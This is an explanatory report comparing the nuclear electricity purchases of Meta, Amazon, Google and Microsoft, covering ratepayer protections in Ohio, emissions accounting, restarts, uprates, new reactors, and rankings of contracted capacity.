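Ohio has rules meant to keep other customers from paying for local power lines built for data centers. In July 2025 the state's utility commission approved a special tariff for data centers in AEP Ohio's area. A company that asks for 1,000 MW has to pay for at least 850 MW even if it uses less (WYSU, 2025). Without such a minimum, a utility could build lines for a data center that never grew to its promised size and charge all its customers for them.

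Regulators rejected a rival settlement that would have set the minimum at 70%, or 700 MW in this example. Sidecat had signed that settlement along with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff*. Meta now cites tariffs for large customers as one of the ways it protects other ratepayers, but in Ohio it had backed a weaker tariff than the one regulators adopted.

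The Intel substation is a better example for Meta. AEP Ohio had expected all its customers to pay for it. Under the proposed arrangement, Meta's charges would cover the full cost in three years, and Intel could use the substation later.

The cost of regional transmission is harder to assign, because a new high-voltage line serves many customers. Fisher and Abi-Nader, who favor letting data centers build private power systems, write that the costs of some upgrades "will spill over to residential ratepayers" when a data center uses the grid. They also call the evidence that data centers raise rates "mixed and inconclusive". The off-grid gas plants avoid this problem. According to a siting board spokesman in *Central Ohio Data Center Will Have Its Own Power Plant* (Beasley, 2026), ratepayers would pay none of the costs of Socrates the Younger.

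Ohio has also begun to address market prices. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO sets process to protect AEP Ohio customers* (2026) describes an order requiring data centers to give 180 days' notice before returning to the utility's default supply. A sudden return could force suppliers to buy a lot of expensive power and spread the cost among households. The order does not stop data centers from raising prices in PJM's regional auction.

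Meta's statement is therefore roughly fair as a description of its own bills, especially given the Ohio tariff, but it is wrong if "full costs" includes what Meta's demand adds to other people's bills. Nobody has published an estimate of Meta's share of the $6.3 billion, but its off-grid gas plants should keep that share smaller than the size of Prometheus suggests. In the short run, those plants do more than the nuclear contracts to protect other customers, but they increase Meta's emissions.

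### How the purchases count in Meta's emissions accounts

Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards that puts emissions from purchased electricity under the heading "Scope 2". A company calculates them in two ways:

- **Location-based:** it multiplies its electricity use by the average emissions of the local grid.
- **Market-based:** it counts the emissions of the power it has bought under contract, using certificates from particular plants.

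If Prometheus used 9 TWh in a year from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, its location-based emissions would be 3.6 million tonnes. If Meta also held 9 million certificates from Perry and Davis-Besse, Prometheus's market-based emissions would be zero.

The two plants can produce about 17.4 million certificates a year, almost twice what Prometheus would need. Vistra describes the power as "zero-carbon energy", so its contracts with Meta presumably include the certificates. Meta wrote in its 2023 sustainability report that certificates for its own data centers come from the same grid region as the data centers. Both plants and Prometheus are in the PJM region.

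This accounting does not test additionality. If Perry's certificates go to Meta, Meta's reported emissions fall and other customers can no longer claim that carbon-free power, but the plants emit the same amount as before. Investors raised this objection in an appeal on a platform run by PRI, a network of responsible investors, arguing that certificates "simply reallocate existing clean energy". They were writing about renewable power, but the objection applies most directly to Clinton, where Meta buys only certificates.

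Ownership of the gas plants also affects how Meta reports their emissions. If Meta controlled the plants, their emissions would be direct (Scope 1), and electricity certificates couldn't cancel them. Because Williams's subsidiary runs the plants, Meta may be able to report the power as purchased electricity instead. Meta's *2025 Responsible Business Practices Report* (2025) defines its claim of net-zero operations by Scope 1 and 2 emissions together, so Meta would have to count any gas emissions that certificates don't cover and balance them with carbon removals.

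Meta says it has matched all its yearly electricity use since 2020. In October 2024 it said it had done this with "new renewable energy". Its current page says "clean and renewable energy", which could include power from old reactors. Meta was already using the broader phrase in December 2024, before it had signed any nuclear contract, so it may not have changed the wording because of reactors.

Yearly matching lets a company apply solar certificates from June to electricity it used on a December night. In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol published draft rules that would require large companies to match their electricity use hour by hour with power that could plausibly reach them. It planned to finish the new standard in 2027.

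Such a rule would make Meta's nuclear contracts more valuable. Perry alone could power Prometheus's computers in almost every hour, and Davis-Besse could cover most of the shortfall while Perry refueled. Meta has supported a different reform through Emissions First, a coalition of companies that wants to measure purchases by the emissions they avoid. That approach could give the Ohio contracts less credit, because a plant that would have run anyway avoids no additional emissions. Hourly matching would not penalize them, because it counts when and where a plant produces power, not whether the buyer caused the plant to exist.

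## How do the deals of Amazon, Google and Microsoft differ?

Amazon mostly buys power from plants that already run, Microsoft is paying for the restart of one closed reactor, and Google has deals of every kind. An unusually large share of Meta's total is still optional. The four companies' methods have become more alike since December 2024. Amazon and Google each signed a large contract with Constellation within a week of each other in autumn 2026, and both contracts resemble Meta's with Vistra.

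| Company | Partner and plant | Size (MW) | Type | Form of payment | First delivery | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Constellation, Crane | 835 | Restart | 20-year PPA | By the end of 2027 | Environmental review complete |
| Amazon | Talen, Susquehanna | 1,920 | Existing | PPA through 2042 | Already started, full volume by 2032 | Contracted |
| Amazon | Vistra, Comanche Peak | 1,200 | Existing | 20-year PPA | Late 2027, full volume by 2032 | Contracted |
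| Amazon | Constellation, Calvert Cliffs | 690 | 500 existing, 190 uprate | 20-year PPA | Uprate from 2030 | Contracted in September 2026 |
| Amazon | X-energy and Energy Northwest | 320, up to 960 | New | Equity stake and development funding | Early 2030s | In development |
| Google | Constellation, several plants | 3,590 | 2,700 existing, 890 uprates | 15-year supply agreement and 20-year PPA | Uprates from 2028 | Contracted in October 2026 |
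| Google | NextEra, Duane Arnold | 615 | Restart | 25-year PPA | 2029 | Contracted |
| Google | Kairos Power | 50, up to 500 | New | Purchase of clean-energy attributes from the first plant | 2030 | In development |
| Google | Elementl Power | At least 1,800 | New | Development funding | No date | Option to buy |
| Meta | Constellation, Clinton | 1,121 | 1,091 existing, 30 uprate | 20-year PPA for certificates | June 2027 | Contracted |
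| Meta | Vistra, three plants | 2,609 | 2,176 existing, 433 uprates | 20-year PPAs | December 2026 | Contracted |
| Meta | TerraPower | 690, up to 2,760 | New | Development funding and energy rights | 2032 at the earliest | No site announced |
| Meta | Oklo | 150, up to 1,200 | New | Prepayment | 2030 at the earliest | Site bought, no license |

Google has also agreed to support uprates at four Georgia Power reactors, but Corio, who runs Google's energy buying, gives no capacity for the uprates. The table omits Google's and Microsoft's fusion power contracts because nobody has yet built a working fusion power plant.

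### Microsoft's restart of Three Mile Island Unit 1

In September 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year PPA that allowed Constellation to plan to reopen Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania. The partial meltdown of 1979 happened in the reactor next to it and did not damage Unit 1, which ran until 2019. Constellation has renamed the unit the Crane Clean Energy Center.

The owner never fully dismantled the Crane plant (Nuclear News, *Crane restart boosted by $1B LPO loan*, 2025), so most of the expensive parts are still there. Constellation has budgeted $1.6 billion for the restart, or about $1.9 million per megawatt, which is less than a sixth of what Vogtle 3 and 4 cost per megawatt.

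The federal government is lending Constellation $1 billion, which would cover a little over 60% of the budget. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes Loan to Restart Nuclear Power Plant in Pennsylvania* (2025) announced the loan on 18 November 2025. The department made its conditional commitment and signed the final loan documents at the same time. It had made only a conditional commitment to Vistra when it announced Vistra's loan in October 2026.

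Constellation still needs permission to run the reactor, because the license of a permanently closed plant no longer allows its owner to load fuel. The NRC and the Energy Department finished their environmental assessment in September 2026 and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The NRC must also determine that the equipment is safe after years idle.

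The grid connection was a separate problem. PJM allows a plant to sell capacity only up to what the network can reliably carry from it, and a plant that closes eventually loses that right. In June, federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 MW of these rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). That covers 91% of Crane's output.

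Constellation originally aimed to reopen the plant in 2028 but now hopes to produce power before the end of 2027 (Acharya, 2026, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*). Even if the restart slips by a year, Microsoft's deal will add power to the PJM grid about three years before Vistra completes its first uprate for Meta.

Microsoft is probably paying more than Meta for nuclear power. When Microsoft's Crane deal was announced, Jefferies estimated its price at $110 to $115 per MWh, around 60% above the firm's later estimate of $70 for Meta's Clinton contract. A higher price is reasonable because Crane needs $1.6 billion of work before it can run, while Clinton was already running.

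Few companies could copy Microsoft, however, because hardly any closed reactors are left in good enough condition to restart. Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) counts three in the country. Google has a contract for one of the others.

### Amazon and the federal ruling on co-location

Amazon's largest nuclear deal began in March 2024, when it paid $650 million for a data center campus beside Susquehanna, a 2.5 GW nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that Talen Energy runs. The campus was to take up to 960 MW directly from the plant. This arrangement is called "behind the meter" because the power doesn't pass through the meter that records what the plant sends to the grid.

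Under the deal, Amazon could get a large amount of power without waiting for new transmission lines. It would also avoid many of the charges that other customers pay for using the grid, and this caused the dispute.

Susquehanna's grid connection agreement limited direct supply to the campus to 300 MW. Talen wanted to raise the limit to 480 MW, which required approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales. Two utilities, AEP and Exelon, objected that the campus would still benefit from the grid, which keeps voltage and frequency steady for everything connected to it, including the plant. If Amazon didn't pay for that, they said, other customers could pay up to $140 million more a year. Talen replied that the campus would not use the grid and so should not pay for it.

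FERC rejected the request on 1 November 2024 by two votes to one, with two of the five commissioners not taking part. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Constellation pushes FERC for PJM rules on co-located generation*, the majority found that the parties had not made a strong enough case for a special contract. The decision applied to one unusual agreement and did not prohibit co-location, but it left other companies unsure what FERC would accept. Constellation soon filed a complaint asking for general rules, warning of a "mishmash of co-location rules" if each transmission utility set its own.

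In December 2025 FERC agreed that PJM's rules were inadequate and ordered PJM to offer co-located customers new types of transmission service, so that a data center that needs little from the grid can reserve and pay for only a small amount of transmission capacity. That made co-location in PJM more practical, but Amazon had already changed its contract.

Amazon and Talen announced the new version of their deal in June 2025. Amazon will buy 1,920 MW, twice the original amount and 77% of the plant's capacity. Deliveries run through 2042, with options to extend, and should reach the full amount by 2032, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Data Center Project Tracker* (2026). The companies agreed to move the existing direct supply onto the grid once Talen had changed the transmission connections, so Amazon will pay transmission charges like other customers.

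Gravel2Gavel and Energy Digital (2026) both value Amazon's contract at about $18 billion, which allows a rough estimate of the price. At the national capacity factor, 1,920 MW produces 15.3 TWh a year. Seventeen years at full volume would total 260 TWh, at a price of about $69 per MWh. If deliveries averaged half the full amount until 2032, the total would be 211 TWh and the price about $85. Amazon is therefore probably paying about what Jefferies estimates for Clinton, and perhaps a little less than Meta will pay for Vistra's uprates.

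### Amazon's other plants and its stake in X-energy

Amazon is buying 1,200 MW from Vistra's Comanche Peak plant in Texas for 20 years, with options to extend for up to 20 more. Vistra's chief executive, Jim Burke, said Amazon would choose a site for a facility to use the power, World Nuclear News reported. Amazon would start using power there in 2027 and reach the full amount by 2032. Burke did not say whether the site would be next to the plant or connect to it directly. FERC has little authority over most of the Texas grid, but the state passed its own law on co-location in 2025.

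The contract also gives the companies options to explore new reactors at Comanche Peak. Meta's agreement with Constellation mentions a possible new reactor at Clinton. No one has committed to building a reactor at either site.

Amazon's newest contract is closest to Meta's deal with Vistra. On 30 September 2026, Amazon agreed to buy 690 MW for 20 years from Calvert Cliffs, Constellation's two-reactor plant in Maryland. Constellation plans to add 190 MW to the plant's 1,790 MW between 2030 and 2032, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026). InternetUA's *Amazon уклала 20-річну угоду на постачання 690 МВт електроенергії у США* (2026), a Ukrainian news brief, says that the 690 MW includes this added capacity and that all of the plant's power will still go to the grid.

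Calvert Cliffs' licenses expire in 2034 and 2036, only a few years after the uprates and before the new contract ends, as is also true of several reactors in Vistra's deal with Meta. Constellation says Amazon's contract will help give it the certainty to apply for 20-year license extensions. It expects to invest $3 billion at the plant, but that money would also benefit the existing reactors, so dividing it by 190 MW would greatly overstate the uprates' cost per megawatt.

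Under Amazon's contract, Constellation will also act as a retail supplier to Amazon's operations in PJM, so the same company will generate the power under the PPA and supply Amazon's sites. Meta has not announced a similar arrangement in Ohio.

Amazon has also bought part of a reactor company. In October 2024 it led a funding round of about $500 million for X-energy, which is developing an 80 MW reactor cooled by helium gas. Energy Northwest, a group of public utilities, plans to build four of these reactors in Washington State, which would be X-energy's first for Amazon. Amazon is paying for early development and has the right to buy the four reactors' output, which would total 320 MW. Energy Northwest could add eight more, bringing the total to 960 MW.

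Amazon and X-energy aim to bring more than 5 GW into operation across the United States by 2039, which would take at least 63 reactors of 80 MW each. Like the later reactors in Meta's deals with TerraPower and Oklo, most of these are not under contract.

### Google's restarts, uprates and new reactors

Google began with new reactors. In October 2024 it agreed to buy power from a series of plants, totaling 500 MW, that the California company Kairos Power would build by 2035. Kairos's reactor uses molten fluoride salt as a coolant. The first plant, Hermes 2, would supply 50 MW to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, from 2030.

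TVA will buy the electricity from the Kairos plant, and Google will buy the clean-energy attributes from TVA to count toward its data centers in Tennessee and Alabama, according to ESG Dive. Meta's Clinton contract also covers only the attributes, but Google's purchase supports a new plant, which would add new power if Kairos completes it.

In May 2025 Google agreed to fund early development at three sites that Elementl Power, a nuclear project developer, would choose and prepare. Each site would have at least 600 MW of capacity, and Google would have the option to buy the power once a plant was running. Elementl had not chosen a reactor design when it signed. The arrangement resembles Meta's agreement with TerraPower, except that Meta chose a particular reactor.

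Google's largest contract for new supply from a single plant is with NextEra Energy, which is restarting the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The plant closed in 2020, and NextEra expects it to return to service in 2029, according to Latitude Media's *Google backs restart of NextEra's defunct Iowa nuclear plant*. Google is buying most of the plant's roughly 615 MW for 25 years, and a local electricity cooperative is buying the rest.

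Until October 2026, almost everything Google had agreed to buy would have come from closed plants or new ones. Then it signed two agreements with Constellation covering nearly 3.6 GW, the total that Enerdata's *Google contracts 3.6 GW of power from Constellation Energy's nuclear fleet (US)* (2026) gives. Most of that power already exists:

- **Uprates:** Google will buy 890 MW for 20 years from uprates at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Constellation will spend more than $4.3 billion on the work.
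- **Existing output:** a separate 15-year agreement covers 2,700 MW from Constellation's plants in PJM.

*Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that the first uprates could deliver power as early as 2028. Google expects all of them by the end of 2032. Meta signed its contracts with Vistra nine months earlier but will get its first uprate only in late 2031 and its last in 2034.

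Corio wrote that Google's deals for uprates and restarts should provide nearly 25% of a federal goal to add 5 GW from existing and closed plants by 2030. That would be about 1,250 MW, of which Duane Arnold accounts for 615 MW. The remaining 630 MW, roughly, would come from uprates at Constellation and Georgia Power. Meta will have at most the 30 MW at Clinton by 2030.

The deal also helps in estimating Vistra's costs. Constellation's budget is about $4.8 million per megawatt of uprate. At that rate, Vistra's 433 MW for Meta would cost about $2.1 billion, half of the $4.2 billion that the Energy Department has offered to lend. This supports the view that much of Vistra's loan is for keeping its plants open, although the cost of an uprate varies a lot between reactors.

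Google is also a supplier in the deal. Constellation will use Google Cloud and its Gemini AI for five years to plan the uprates and help run its plants. The companies haven't published what they are paying each other, so outsiders can't tell whether the cloud contract affected the price of the power.

### Did Meta's open request make a difference?

Meta's open request for proposals in December 2024 set the company apart from its rivals. Analysts told Camacho that the request could help Meta sort through the options, from large conventional reactors to small new ones.

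Meta's request for proposals had a partial precedent. In March 2024, Google, Microsoft and the steelmaker Nucor announced that they would ask developers for information about projects that could supply clean power at all hours, including advanced nuclear plants. But that request also covered other technologies, and it was meant to identify possible projects rather than to hold a competition for a set amount of nuclear capacity.

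Meta also bought nuclear power outside its request for proposals. The request accounts for 6.6 GW of its 7.7 GW, and the separate Clinton deal accounts for the rest.

There is not much evidence that an open competition gave Meta a better choice of partners or a lower price. Vistra had already sold 1,200 MW at Comanche Peak to Amazon without a public request, and Constellation has now sold nuclear power to all four companies. The prices are confidential, and the rough estimates for Meta's contracts are no lower than the estimate for Amazon's contract with Talen.

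The request may have mattered more for new reactors. Meta received over 50 proposals and could compare TerraPower and Oklo with companies it might never have approached. Smaller developers could also be considered without knowing anyone at Meta. Still, Google and Amazon had found developers of new reactors through negotiation before Meta published its request.

### Buying through the grid is now normal

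Until June 2025, Amazon differed from Meta in taking power directly from a nuclear plant, Susquehanna, next to its data center. Amazon has since redesigned that contract to use the grid, and it is also buying power from Calvert Cliffs through the grid. Microsoft's power from Crane and Google's from Constellation will also be delivered to the grid, as will Meta's from Vistra.

Comanche Peak may be an exception. If Amazon builds beside the plant and connects to it directly, it will have a co-located nuclear supply of 1,200 MW. The public description of the contract is also consistent with Amazon building elsewhere on the Texas grid.

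Amazon turned to the grid partly because FERC had refused its first plan, but buying through the grid also has practical advantages. The grid can keep supplying a data center when a reactor stops to refuel, while a data center connected directly to the reactor has to arrange its own backup. A company buying through the grid can also divide the output among many sites. However, the local utility may take years to connect a large data center, even if the company has bought plenty of power.

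Meta has dealt with that delay in Ohio by using gas plants next to its buildings, with no grid connection. It therefore uses on-site power on a large scale, but not nuclear power. Meta and its rivals no longer differ in whether they buy nuclear power from the grid or through co-location, though the question remains open for Comanche Peak.

### Prepayment, development funding and shares

All the hyperscalers except Microsoft are putting money into reactors that don't exist yet. They get different things in return:

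- **Prepayment:** Meta pays Oklo now and takes the value in electricity later. If Oklo becomes a very successful company, Meta gains nothing extra on the amount it prepaid.
- **Development funding:** Meta pays for early work on two TerraPower reactors, and Google pays for early work at Elementl's three sites. The money mainly buys a better chance that the plants will exist, along with a claim on their output.
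- **Shares:** Amazon owns part of X-energy, so it gains if the company sells reactors to other customers. But owning shares does not by itself entitle Amazon to any power.

Suppose a company puts $100 million into a reactor developer worth $1 billion, including the new money. If it buys shares, it owns 10%. If the developer is worth $5 billion ten years later and has issued no more shares, the stake is worth $500 million. If the company prepays for power instead, it gets $100 million off its electricity bills, plus whatever discount it negotiated for paying early. If the developer goes bankrupt, the shares are probably worth nothing, while a prepaying customer may have a claim on the fuel or other assets.

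Amazon also has mixed interests because it owns part of its supplier, X-energy. As a buyer, it wants cheap reactors, but as a shareholder it benefits when X-energy charges other customers more. Meta has a simpler relationship with Oklo, though it has less influence over how Oklo spends the money.

Unlike Meta, Amazon owns shares in the reactor company X-energy, but its deal is otherwise much like Meta's agreement with TerraPower. Amazon is paying for development in Washington State and has rights to the output of the first four reactors there.

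Among the deals announced by Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, only Meta's with Oklo is a prepayment for power from a new reactor. Equinix had made a prepayment to Oklo before Meta did.

Google's series of plants with Kairos comes closest to Meta's original idea of ordering several units to bring the cost down. Corio said lessons from Hermes 2 would make later reactors cheaper. If that 50 MW plant goes badly, Google will have supported one small reactor, whereas TerraPower's first site for Meta would have two reactors of 345 MW each.

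### Existing plants, new plants or both?

Of the four companies, only Microsoft relies on a single type of project. Amazon combines existing plants with an uprate and new reactors, which Energy Digital calls a "spread bet". Google now has the broadest range because it also has a restart.

Meta's mix of nuclear deals was more distinctive in January 2026. Amazon then had contracts for existing plants and plans for new ones, but no major uprate, and Google had hardly any contracts with operating plants. The October deal made Google's mix much more like Meta's.

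New reactors account for 51% of Meta's 7.7 GW total, which includes Clinton, compared with about a fifth of Amazon's total and a little over a third of Google's. These figures count the full amount that each developer may build.

The recent uprate deals can also be compared by how much of the power is new:

| Deal | Total (MW) | Uprates (MW) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Constellation, June 2025 | 1,121 | 30 | 3% |
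| Meta and Vistra, January 2026 | 2,609 | 433 | 17% |
| Amazon and Constellation, September 2026 | 690 | 190 | 28% |
| Google and Constellation, October 2026 | 3,590 | 890 | 25% |

The share of new capacity was higher in the autumn deals. One likely reason is political pressure on data centers in PJM to bring their own supply. Krishnan reported that Google presented its agreement as a response to PJM's "Bring Your Own Power" framework and a White House pledge to protect ratepayers. Another reason may be that Constellation had more uprates to offer in October 2026 than in June 2025.

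Even so, at least 72% of the power in each of these deals comes from plants that are already running. The objection to Meta's purchase from Perry and Davis-Besse applies equally to Google's 2,700 MW and most of what Amazon is buying. Corio wrote that other customers would pay none of the cost of the uprates. That may be true of the equipment, but the statement, like Meta's similar promise, doesn't cover the effect of new data centers on market prices.

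### Is Meta the largest corporate buyer of nuclear power?

Meta can still fairly call itself one of the most significant corporate buyers of nuclear power, but whether it is the largest depends on which capacity is counted. In the table below, capacity is contracted if the company has announced an agreement to buy the power or its certificates. The rest is capacity that the company is helping to develop or has an option to buy.

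| Company | Contracted, existing (MW) | Contracted, added (MW) | All contracted (MW) | Funded or optional (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2,700 | 1,555 | 4,255 | 2,250 | 6,505 |
| Amazon | 3,620 | 190 | 3,810 | 960 | 4,770 |
| Meta | 3,267 | 463 | 3,730 | 3,960 | 7,690 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 835 | 835 | 0 | 835 |

"Added" capacity means uprates, restarts and new reactors. Meta's figures cover Clinton and the three January agreements but exclude any later purchases.

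**Google has the most capacity under contract, and Meta has the most once options are included.** Meta led on both measures in January, with 3,730 MW under contract, against 3,120 MW for Amazon and less than 700 MW for Google. The Calvert Cliffs deal on 30 September put Amazon 80 MW ahead of Meta in contracted capacity, and Google passed both on 6 October.

Counting only contracts for added capacity changes the order again. Google is first with at least 1,555 MW, consistent with Corio's statement that Google's uprates and restarts will provide over 1.5 GW. Microsoft is second, although its overall total is by far the smallest, because its one restart is larger than all of Meta's and Amazon's contracted uprates combined.

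Several choices in the table affect the result:

- **Clinton:** without this certificates-only deal, Meta's contracts fall to 2,609 MW, well behind Amazon's.
- **Duane Arnold:** the table gives Google the whole plant, although the cooperative is buying part of it. Google would still be first as long as it takes more than 170 MW.
- **X-energy:** the table includes only the 960 MW planned in Washington State. If one counted the whole 5 GW that Amazon and X-energy hope to build, Amazon's total would be more than 8.8 GW, and it would replace Meta at the top. But that is a goal for 2039, and Amazon has not announced rights to specific plants for most of it.

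Contracts with unnamed customers make any ranking less certain. Vistra's first filing about Comanche Peak described Amazon only as a "large, investment-grade company", so a count of Amazon's contracts at that point would have missed 1,200 MW. In August 2026 Constellation reported another 920 MW of nuclear contracts starting between 2029 and 2032. It named only one buyer, Walmart, which is taking 176 MW, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*.

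If Meta had bought all of the other 744 MW, it would have 4,474 MW under contract and would be ahead of Google. Amazon would be in first place if it had bought the full amount. There is no sign that a single company bought it all, and some or all of it may have gone to companies outside the four. Oracle, for example, is to take output from the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, as World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) reported. The whole plant has only about 1,200 MW, so that deal alone does not bring Oracle close to the three largest buyers.
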